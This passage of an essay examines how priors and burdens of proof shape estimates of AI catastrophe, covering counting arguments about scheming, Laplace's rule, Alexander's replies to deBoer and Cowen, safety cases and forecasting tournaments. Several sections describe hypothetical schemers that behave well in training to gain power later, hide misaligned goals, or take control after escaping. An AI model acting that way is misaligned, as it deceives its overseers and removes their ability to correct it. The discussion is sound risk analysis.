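Even with dice, indifference works because people know how dice are designed. The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often. Treating every orientation of a die in space as equally likely would wrongly predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. They also discuss a fix proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to the quantity that explains the others. This requires knowing how the cube factory works. If a dial there sets the length of the sides, we should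 spread our uncertainty evenly over lengths, and the probabilities for areas and volumes follow.

### Counting possible goals

Several arguments for AI catastrophe rely on counting. An AI system could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and only a few of them are compatible with human survival. So unless we have a reason to expect one of those few, we should expect one of the others.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a later report by Carlsmith, discusses this argument as it applies to schemers, which are systems that behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards. In training, developers adjust a neural network's internal numbers in many small steps that each tend to improve its score. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it get what it wants later, whereas other systems need a fairly specific goal to score well. There are therefore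 "more" high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring systems, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

Carlsmith found a looser version, which he called the hazy counting argument, more compelling. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admitted that the argument is not especially principled, but thought much of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some form of it.

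Belrose and Pope responded with a parody, which wrongly predicts that training will produce networks that only memorise their training examples. It argues that a network that works on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do anything on new examples. There are therefore more networks of the second kind, so training should produce one of those. They applied this reasoning to an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of the others right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. But the network learned to solve problems it hadn't been trained on.

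Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some to fail on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Their weights were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope concluded that training is nothing like a random draw, so the number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will produce one. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, attacked the same arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay. He worried that some proposals then circulating in Washington were based on unsound reasoning.

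The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers. Many different settings compute the same function, and simple functions have more such settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn addition, so the parody fails. Networks may still not learn the goals their makers intend, because the simplest goal that fits the training may be a different one.

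Another commenter argued that good performance on new examples is poor evidence about goals. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on unfamiliar problems, but a scheming one would keep answering correctly for as long as that served its goals. This argument holds only if the system can already plan and deceive. The commenter agreed that counting arguments add almost nothing if there are other reasons to rule out such scheming.

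Critics of counting arguments can point to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. A huge number of strange goals would also have fitted the new games, but the system learned the intended one. The experiment supports both sides to some extent, since the system first learned the wrong goal but a small change to its training corrected it. The researchers could see the mistake in this case, but Thorstad, who finds the general argument from misaligned goals unpersuasive, accepts that such goals may be hard to detect, partly because a system might have reasons to hide them.

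More recent discussions have focused on where AI systems come from. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same reasoning in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and compares it with creationist calculations that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Those calculations leave out natural selection, which preserves small improvements, and the resemblance between working proteins. AI developers also build on human writing and their own earlier systems. Gyges still concludes that incautious developers could cause a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than that they will.

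The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, from May 2026, compares the choice of what to count with a map projection that makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa. A commenter objected that friendly minds would occupy a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds. The author replied that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs again and again. The author thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

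Judging by the commenter's numbers, which were only illustrative, the initial count matters little in the end. The commenter gave astronomically small odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, then raised them to about 20% for one trained on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. Almost all of the increase came from beliefs about training. The initial count describes an untrained network, which nobody would deploy.

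Refuting the counting argument does not establish the 0.1% either, because if the number of possible schemers is uninformative, it can't support a low figure any more than a high one. Belrose and Pope need separate evidence that training avoids schemers, and they briefly offered two pieces. The first is that modern networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This is less convincing for systems that reason at length in writing before they answer, as many now do. The second is that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply once it can escape. A reader who doubts both claims has no good reason to keep the 0.1%.

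### Years without a catastrophe

Another kind of ignorance prior uses only the length of time that has passed without a catastrophe. Suppose that every year carries the same unknown chance r, and that every value of r from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The probability of n quiet years is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). After n quiet years, the probability that the next m will be quiet too is 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1). Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in those m years:

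m/(n + m + 1)

This is a form of Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. The table applies it to the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The results are simple arithmetic from rounded starting points.

| Start of the count | Quiet years so far | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | 300,000 | 0.025% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.6% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 47% |
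| AI research | 70 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 94% |
| Today | 0 | 98.7% |

Every row assumes that all possible annual chances of catastrophe are equally likely, and the last row shows the effect most clearly. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is 50%, so anything sufficiently new looks almost certain to cause one. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions, 70 years without a catastrophe lead to about 30% instead of 51%.

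Neither the first row nor the fourth is a sensible baseline for AI. There were no computers for nearly all of the 300,000 years, so surviving them is evidence about risks like asteroids and volcanoes, not about AI. The 70 years are hardly better, because early AI programs played draughts and proved simple theorems, and could not have ended the world. The rule works only if the chance of catastrophe was about the same in the past as it will be in the future, and both sides expect AI to change.

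A prior of exactly zero can never rise, because its odds are zero and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. One critic of AI forecasts argued that any estimate should start from zero because the base rate for human extinction is zero. Someone who started there would have to remain certain of safety whatever the evidence, even if a catastrophe had begun.

As with the 81 harmless inventions, a record without catastrophe doesn't rule out real danger, and a shorter record rules out less. If the annual chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 years without one, and the chance of one by 2100 would be roughly 0.07%. For a record of only 70 years, the same 5% chance of getting through corresponds to an annual chance of catastrophe of about 4%, which adds up to 96% by 2100.

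### The chance of living at a special time

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer applies a similar prior to claims that AI will soon transform the world. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years and that a lucky person lives for 100. A lifetime is then about 0.033% of human history (he mistakenly gives 0.33%), so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within ours. deBoer allows that some people do live at special times, but he wants extraordinary evidence that we are among them, because everyone is inclined to think their own time matters. He spreads the probability evenly over calendar years, so his prior matches the first row of the table (74 years are 0.025% of 300,000).

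Alexander objected in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that counting years is right only for some events. It works for asteroids, which are as likely to strike in one century as another. For great playwrights we should count people, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. For inventions we should count technological and economic progress, much of which is recent. World output has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year, so two thirds of the total increase has happened while he has been alive. If every doubling counts equally, the share is about 20%. As with the cubes, the prior depends on what we treat as evenly spread, but here we know something about where inventions come from, which is a reason to count progress rather than years.

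On this basis, Alexander gave a prior of about 15% that history's most exciting advance so far falls in deBoer's lifetime. He doubled this to about 30% for another change as large as farming or industry in a lifetime, because two such changes have happened. He tentatively suggested 7% for an apocalypse, but conceded that this figure measures how surprised we should be to find ourselves alive at the end of the world, rather than how likely the world is to end. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would be there to see it.

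Alexander also thought that evidence should quickly override such priors. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers, who had nuclear weapons in mind, made the same point with aeroplanes. About one flight in ten million ends with the loss of the aircraft, but a passenger who has just seen a wing come off should no longer rely on that figure.

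This limits how useful the special-time prior is as a baseline. A reader who rejects Carlsmith's argument still knows that she lives among eight billion people, in an age of computers and rapid invention, so she has no reason to return to the 0.025% that would suit someone who knew only that they were born at some point in human history.

### How many things can cost a tenth of the future

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a low prior that doesn't depend on dates. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah summarises a conversation in which Christiano argued that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, no value would be left. The prior that any particular thing does so should therefore be low. Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so a 10% chance of losing everything counts as a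 10% loss.

If each threat destroys a tenth of the value the others leave, 22 threats would leave about 10% of the future's value and 44 would leave about 1%. Someone who thinks at least half of the value will survive can believe in at most six such threats. Suppose there were 1,000 candidates, a number invented for illustration, and no way to tell them apart. Each would have at most a 0.6% chance of being one of the six. But people single out AI because a system that can outthink them seems more likely to destroy a tenth of the future's value than an ordinary invention such as a better refrigerator.

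Readers of the newsletter questioned the limit. One imagined several "death stars" arriving in turn, each destroying 90% of the remaining value, so that it falls from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1. This is arithmetically possible because Christiano's limit applies only if we already expect much of the future's value to survive, which a pessimist may deny. Another reader described a world in which AI, disease and nuclear war would each guarantee catastrophe. Removing any one of them would then achieve nothing, so each would seem harmless when considered separately, although removing all three would save the future.

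Christiano let arguments move him far from his prior, which is relevant to skeptics who borrow it. He started out optimistic, since developers will obviously try to make AI do what they want. He then considered two arguments for doom, that a dangerous system might behave well until it could take over, and that nobody has a precise idea of "doing the right thing" with which to select a safe system. He also saw several ways disaster might still be avoided, for example if the problem turned out to be easy or people agreed not to build such systems. He estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve that loss.

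### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Ignorance can also seem like a reason not to worry. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, observed that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what changes they would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and existential risk as one distant possibility among many.

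Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He considered three ways to make sense of it. One is that Cowen might mean that things rarely kill humanity, so we should assume AI won't unless we have strong evidence. In response, Alexander asked what we would think if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would be as ignorant as anyone could be, and we couldn't settle whether the visitors were dangerous by pointing to our past survival.

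Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might be long dead. But then anyone could lower the estimated risk from the ship by thinking of more harmless outcomes. This argument again relies on the principle of indifference, applied to a list that someone made up. And even if a hundred scenarios were equally likely, twenty of them might end in catastrophe, for a total risk of 20%.

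On the third reading, the chance of anything unproven is zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who said early in the COVID-19 outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen's essay is more careful than the fallacy, though. He expected AI to cause great upheaval, supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. His main reason for going ahead was that the stability of recent decades was ending anyway, so it could not be preserved by holding AI back. This argument about what to do could succeed even if the risk were substantial. But it requires comparing a future with rapid AI progress to one without, and Cowen was confident that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of such technologies, it is hard to see what that confidence is based on.

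His remark that destruction is easier to describe than how everything hangs together is stronger. It gives a reader another reason to treat gripping stories of ruin as weak evidence, but discounting them only returns her to her prior. Radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic, as a comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* put it. Such uncertainty would count against Alexander's estimate at the time, 33%, just as much as against a confident 0.1%.

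### Holding a range of probabilities

Because a single baseline is hard to choose, a reader might use a range of probabilities instead, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. A range lets her distinguish a coin she knows is fair from a question she knows nothing about, while a single figure of 50% would not.

Suppose her baseline runs from 0.025% to 51%, the figures that the rule of succession gives for the history of humanity and the history of AI research. Giving her overall credence as a range shows how much it depends on the baseline. If her trust in Carlsmith's 5% is 50%, her overall credence runs from 2.5% to 28%. If her trust is 90%, it runs from 4.5% to 9.6%.

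A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that anyone's bets would reveal a more definite belief. Suppose bets could be settled even after an extinction, and someone offers you a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, in return for one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, but accepting only commits you to thinking that extinction is less than 99.999999999% likely, which leaves a very wide range of possible beliefs. The post's author replied tentatively that someone who is deeply uncertain might turn down bets near even odds and accept them at more extreme odds. Such a person would be acting consistently on a range of credences.

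Refusing both sides of a bet is harder for a government, which has to either restrict AI development or allow it. If the case for restriction is strong at 28% and weak at 2.5%, a government can't use a range that includes both to decide until it adds a rule. It might plan for the worst figure in the range or take the midpoint, but then it is basing its decision on a single number.

A reader so cautious that her range runs from 0% to 100% also can't learn from evidence, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move a range of 0.025–51% to about 0.25–91%, but it would leave hers unchanged. To learn anything, she has to exclude the extremes, and she needs some knowledge of the world to decide where her range should begin and end.

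Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, instead proposes keeping the range and weighting each figure in it. He argues that the spread of possible risks matters at least as much as the central estimate. In most models of AI catastrophe, several steps must all happen, so worlds with a very low risk outnumber those with a very high one. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks each of six steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, with both values equally likely and independent across steps. The average risk is about 1.6%, but the risk is about 0.4% or less in roughly two thirds of the 64 possible combinations, and 26% in one of them.

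A reader with these weights should still put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6%, because the rare dangerous combinations count towards the average. But the spread does affect the value of finding out more. If she could learn through research which combination is real, she would probably find that the risk is much lower than 1.6%, with a small chance of finding that it is many times higher.

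## Burden of proof

When skeptics and proponents cannot agree on a prior, they often place the burden of proof on each other. Both can be right, because "burden of proof" can mean who must speak next in a debate, how much evidence a person needs before believing something, or who must show that an action is safe before taking it.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes a duty to provide evidence from a duty to have it. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to defend the claim, but someone who denies it has to give a reason. The duty to provide evidence falls unevenly because debates go faster when nobody has to argue for what everyone accepts. Once the denier has given a reason, the duty shifts to the others, who have to respond.

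By contrast, Aijaz and colleagues argue that the duty to have evidence falls equally on both sides if people only want to know the truth, because anything that raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. A skeptic who is 99.9% sure that there will be no catastrophe therefore needs grounds for that figure, even if nobody asks for them.

The burden of proof can become uneven when people have to act. In one example, a man comes to clean the gutters, finds his ladder too short and considers borrowing another. If he doesn't know whether the other ladder is safe, he shouldn't climb it, because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters. He doesn't need to believe the ladder is unsafe to decide against climbing it. By contrast, a driver at a fork in the road, who would lose the same amount of time by wrongly turning left or right, should follow the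 better evidence.

### A threshold, not a prior

The idea of a burden of proof is most developed in law, where a court must reach a verdict even if the evidence is poor. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, discuss an example from the legal scholar J. H. Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, and B wants M not to. M will keep his money unless A persuades him that the investment is profitable. A therefore loses if M stays in doubt, and B may not need to say anything.

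A bears the burden of proof because of what M will do if nobody persuades him. People who fear AI are in A's position if the government lets companies train any model they like until someone proves a danger, while companies are in that position if they need a licence first. A new law could therefore shift the burden even if nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars had too hastily applied the legal idea of a burden of proof to ordinary argument. A court needs a threshold because it has to decide. People discussing whether something is true may only want to adjust how strongly they believe it, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno disagree because they think everyday arguments also have an underlying issue that one side must prove. But even if they are right, such a burden only determines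 how strong a case must be to succeed, and doesn't determine how probable the claim was beforehand.

The threshold for action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A legal article, *The Uncertainty of Proof*, gives a formula for juries. Let P be the probability of guilt, Di the harm done by convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm done by acquitting a guilty one. The jury should convict only if P × Dg is greater than (1 − P) × Di, which rearranges to

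P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

If convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 99%. The prior probability of guilt affects how much evidence the jury needs to reach that threshold, but not the threshold itself.

People sometimes treat the presumption of innocence as a low prior probability of guilt. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, rejects this reading. Juries convict roughly 80% of the people who go to trial, and he infers that most defendants are guilty. Jurors can't make themselves believe without evidence that a defendant is probably innocent, but they can easily accept that they have seen no proof of guilt yet. An acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case. So a skeptic who treats AI as innocent until proven guilty can't conclude from that presumption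 that it is probably harmless.

A commenter who taught the subject and gave the 99-to-1 example defended a low prior for a different reason. Jurors who are already suspicious because the police made an arrest may count the same evidence twice when they hear the police's reasons in court. Someone who worries about AI because experts do can make the same mistake when reading the experts' arguments.

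The commenter's students usually treated the execution of an innocent person as infinitely bad. That puts the threshold of proof at 100%, so no evidence could justify a death sentence. Likewise, anyone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad and needless delay as only finitely bad could never let a company train a powerful model, because no test can reduce the probability of disaster to zero.

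### Thorstad and Chappell on who must argue

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, comes closer to treating the burden of proof as a prior. Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future should be a leading moral priority. Thorstad considers several of their claims implausible before looking at the evidence, and thinks the evidence for them is insufficient, so in his view people should start with a low credence and stay near it. His examples include the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. The exchange was mainly about the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now and will later fall, and not about the arguments for a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, which Thorstad has also criticised.

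The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad objected to defending a claim by giving it a 1% probability without new evidence. He pointed out that people can invent any number of striking claims about the future, and that most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. As an example, he imagined a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he could easily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

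The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that make the future look most valuable combine several claims: existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, the risk per century will become 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller, and it will stay that low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad saw no obvious reason to give all of these claims together a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000. He added that assigning small probabilities has a much larger effect when people do it repeatedly. Someone who gives 1% to each of three independent claims gives one in a million to all three being true.

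Chappell replied that reasonable people can disagree about what is implausible to begin with. He took Thorstad to be assuming that people would certainly not settle other star systems within two thousand years, and he found that assumption extremely implausible. He wrote that treating your own priors as justified by default, and the other side's as unjustified until they supply extensive argument, is "just stacking the deck". He thought people who want to persuade someone should look for neutral ground and offer reasons to change that person's mind.

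About two hours before this objection, Thorstad had commented in the same discussion that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because readers' priors differ "quite dramatically", and that he wants readers to judge for themselves how badly an argument fares. This is somewhat at odds with his post, which makes a very low probability the default for everyone.

Chappell is right that a default needs a defence, but Thorstad offers one, based on how many detailed claims compete with each other. Another commenter, David Mathers, was unsure who was right but thought the carols were a poor comparison. He argued that risk could fall in many ways and that people will try to reduce it because they generally want to survive, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols.

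Thorstad's defence also applies less well to AI catastrophe than to the time of perils hypothesis. Many different events could make the claim "AI causes an existential catastrophe this century" true, and the claim implies nothing about the next million years. A pessimist who expects the danger to continue indefinitely can therefore reject the time of perils hypothesis and still give AI catastrophe a high probability.

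### Extraordinary claims

Skeptics often defend a low prior probability with the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The arithmetic is correct: a claim that starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, and one that starts at one in a million needs a ratio of nearly a million. But applying the rule requires a prior, and calling a prediction extraordinary asserts a low one without giving any reason for it.

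Holden Karnofsky (2021), then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, examined the rule in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post about when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He accepted the rule but denied that such AI within a few decades is as extraordinary as it sounds. His first reaction had been that these forecasts were too wild, and he tried to work out what could justify that reaction. He suggested that there is usually a simple way of looking at a wild claim that makes it improbable. If a founder predicts that her start-up will be the next Google, for example, one can point out that nearly all start-ups fail to become anything like Google. This gives a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

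Choosing a prior is difficult because different simple views give very different ones. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. The table shows some starting points he considered. The last column gives the calculated likelihood ratio needed to get from each one to 15%.

| Way of looking at the claim | Starting probability | Ratio needed |
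|---|---|---|
| Civilisation lasts billions of years, and every century has an equal chance | Under 1 in 10 million | Over 1.7 million |
| Humanity's future is as long as its past, on the longest estimate of that past | 1 in 100,000 | About 17,600 |
| People will launch a lasting galactic civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years | About 1 in 1,000 | About 180 |

So the evidence required for the same conclusion can differ by a factor of about 10,000. Karnofsky preferred the last of these views and accepted that he still had a burden of proof under it. He then cited recent economic growth as a reason to think our time is unusual, as Alexander did in his reply to deBoer.

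Karnofsky thought the burden was much lighter for the claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2100. An Open Philanthropy report estimated a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by then, based on little more than how long people had tried to build it and how much effort they had put in. His own estimate for transformative AI was about two thirds, and moving from 20% to that figure would require a likelihood ratio of only 8. Neither figure can serve as a baseline for catastrophe, though, because transformative AI might arrive and turn out well.

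Karnofsky was also wary of rejecting a claim just because it sounds wild or makes someone's cause seem hugely important. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusted any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. But a rule that misleads the people of one century in a thousand is right for everyone else. The stronger objection is that people who follow the rule may never look at evidence that could show whether they live in the most important century.

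### When missing proof counts

The lack of proof that AI will cause a catastrophe is a fact about the arguments people have produced so far, not about AI. A skeptic may give it as her reason for doubt, but if she starts at a 1% probability of catastrophe, reads an argument, finds it worthless and stays at 1%, her doubt comes from her low prior and not from the bad argument.

Missing evidence counts against a claim if the evidence would probably have turned up by now had the claim been true. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses the example of a drug that has shown no toxic effects. How reassuring this is depends on how good the tests were and how likely the drug was to be toxic before testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of drugs of some kind are toxic and that a test clears 95% of the safe ones. If the test catches 90% of the toxic drugs,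 one that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being toxic. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8.6%.

Hahn and Oaksford use the same reasoning to explain why it is absurd to believe in ghosts just because nobody has disproved them. We have no good test for ghosts, so the lack of disproof is weak evidence that they exist, and most people already think ghosts very unlikely. The form of the argument is no worse than in the drug case.

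Failing to find a convincing argument for AI catastrophe can also be evidence against it. Suppose a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% looks for the best case she can find and remains unconvinced. If she would have had an 80% chance of finding a convincing argument if catastrophe were coming, and a 10% chance if it were not, she should lower her estimate to about 0.2%. If those chances were 12% and 10%, her estimate should stay at almost exactly 1%. Proponents who expect the danger to remain hard to prove until very late would choose numbers closer to 12% and 10%. They can then dismiss the lack of proof without contradicting themselves, but their view becomes harder to test, and finding a convincing argument should hardly raise her estimate.

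### Proponents' versions

Some proponents put the burden of proof on the optimists. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody has proved that people can control superintelligent AI, and that researchers who assume they can should prove it first. It could be reasonable to require this proof before anyone builds such a system, for the same reason that the man should not climb the unfamiliar ladder. But the lack of proof doesn't show that control is impossible, because people might control a system without being able to prove that they can. The skeptic's appeal to missing proof has the same weakness.

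In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne instead ask what would have to be true for humanity to survive. They describe four possibilities. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

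This makes the optimist say which story she is relying on, which is fair in a debate. But it supports a high estimate of risk less than one might expect, because humanity needs only one of the stories to come true. If each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have failed (an invented figure), the chance that all four fail is about 6%, close to Carlsmith's original estimate. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 41%. As in the multiple-stage fallacy, reluctance to give extreme probabilities can make catastrophe look too unlikely.

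In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the researchers who worked on the collider case, describes a common approach to unprecedented disasters, which is to start with an extremely small probability and raise it only in response to hard evidence. He prefers to start with a probability that reflects his overall impressions and then adjust it. For AI, he started from experts' roughly even odds that AI would outperform people at almost every task within a century, and thought we shouldn't be shocked if such systems then took control of our future. He put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten.

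Ord recognised that the two approaches give similar answers when there is plenty of evidence, so his advice matters most when there is little. It keeps people from assuming that a disaster is nearly impossible just because it would be the first of its kind. But it does not help two people whose overall impressions differ. A reader discounting a chain argument also has to be careful, because her impression of AI may come partly from that argument.

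### Showing safety before acting

In several industries, whoever wants to operate something dangerous must already show that it is safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to write a safety case for each offshore installation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the company's controls would stop the model, or that the model can be trusted not to try. A regulator can ask for a safety case without thinking that the platform will probably burn or that the model will probably escape.

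Suppose a company wants to train a new model, and a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe model (a figure invented for this example). By the same reasoning as in the jury formula, the company should go ahead only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. A reader who puts it at 1% can say she doesn't believe the model will cause a catastrophe. But her estimate is ten times the threshold, so she should still demand evidence of safety before training starts.

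The next table shows how strong that evidence must be for people with different starting credences. The last column gives the largest share of dangerous models that could pass the company's tests without making the evidence too weak, assuming that every safe model passes.

| Credence in catastrophe | Likelihood ratio needed in favour of safety | Dangerous models that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | None | No limit |
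| 1% | 10 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 111 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 999 | 0.1% |

People who disagree about the probability can thus agree that the company must supply evidence but disagree about how much. But someone who starts at 0.01% has no reason to ask for any. People can also dispute how much worse a catastrophe would be than delay. A skeptic may count the patients who would die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped discover, or point out that a less careful competitor might build the model anyway. If a catastrophe is only 49 times as bad as delay, the threshold rises to 2%, and the reader who puts the probability at 1% should let the company proceed.

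A safety case is also a long argument, so she has to discount it as she would an argument for catastrophe. Suppose the company's case looks excellent, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. By the discounting formula, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.1% to her overall credence in catastrophe. That is enough to reach the stricter threshold, even if a sound case would reduce the risk to zero.

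## How opposed forecasters chose their starting points

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurate forecasts are, has twice asked people worried about AI risk and people skeptical of it to estimate the danger numerically and debate their estimates for weeks. The results show which baselines both sides used and how little they changed their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly political ones, up to about two years ahead. The rest were mainly experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

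*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about other threats, such as nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much larger for AI.

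Some readers blamed the tournament for the continued disagreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI extinction, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little. One participant had noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and another said that team discussions dwindled. If these critics were right, more time and better opponents should have brought the two sides closer.

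### Two months of argument

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups' medians don't estimate what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe.

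Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read Karnofsky's series on the most important century and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as that group described them itself. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

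The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion, about 1% of today's. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a permanent AI takeover in which billions of people still live in a working economy.

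| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The skeptics did not clearly move in either direction, since their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one participant gave a reason directly about a baseline, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

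### A slow world and a more capable species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups started from different views of history. The skeptics, like Narayanan and Kapoor, tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants, like Russell, started from the observation that extinctions have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species.

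Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, when humanity had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside something smarter.

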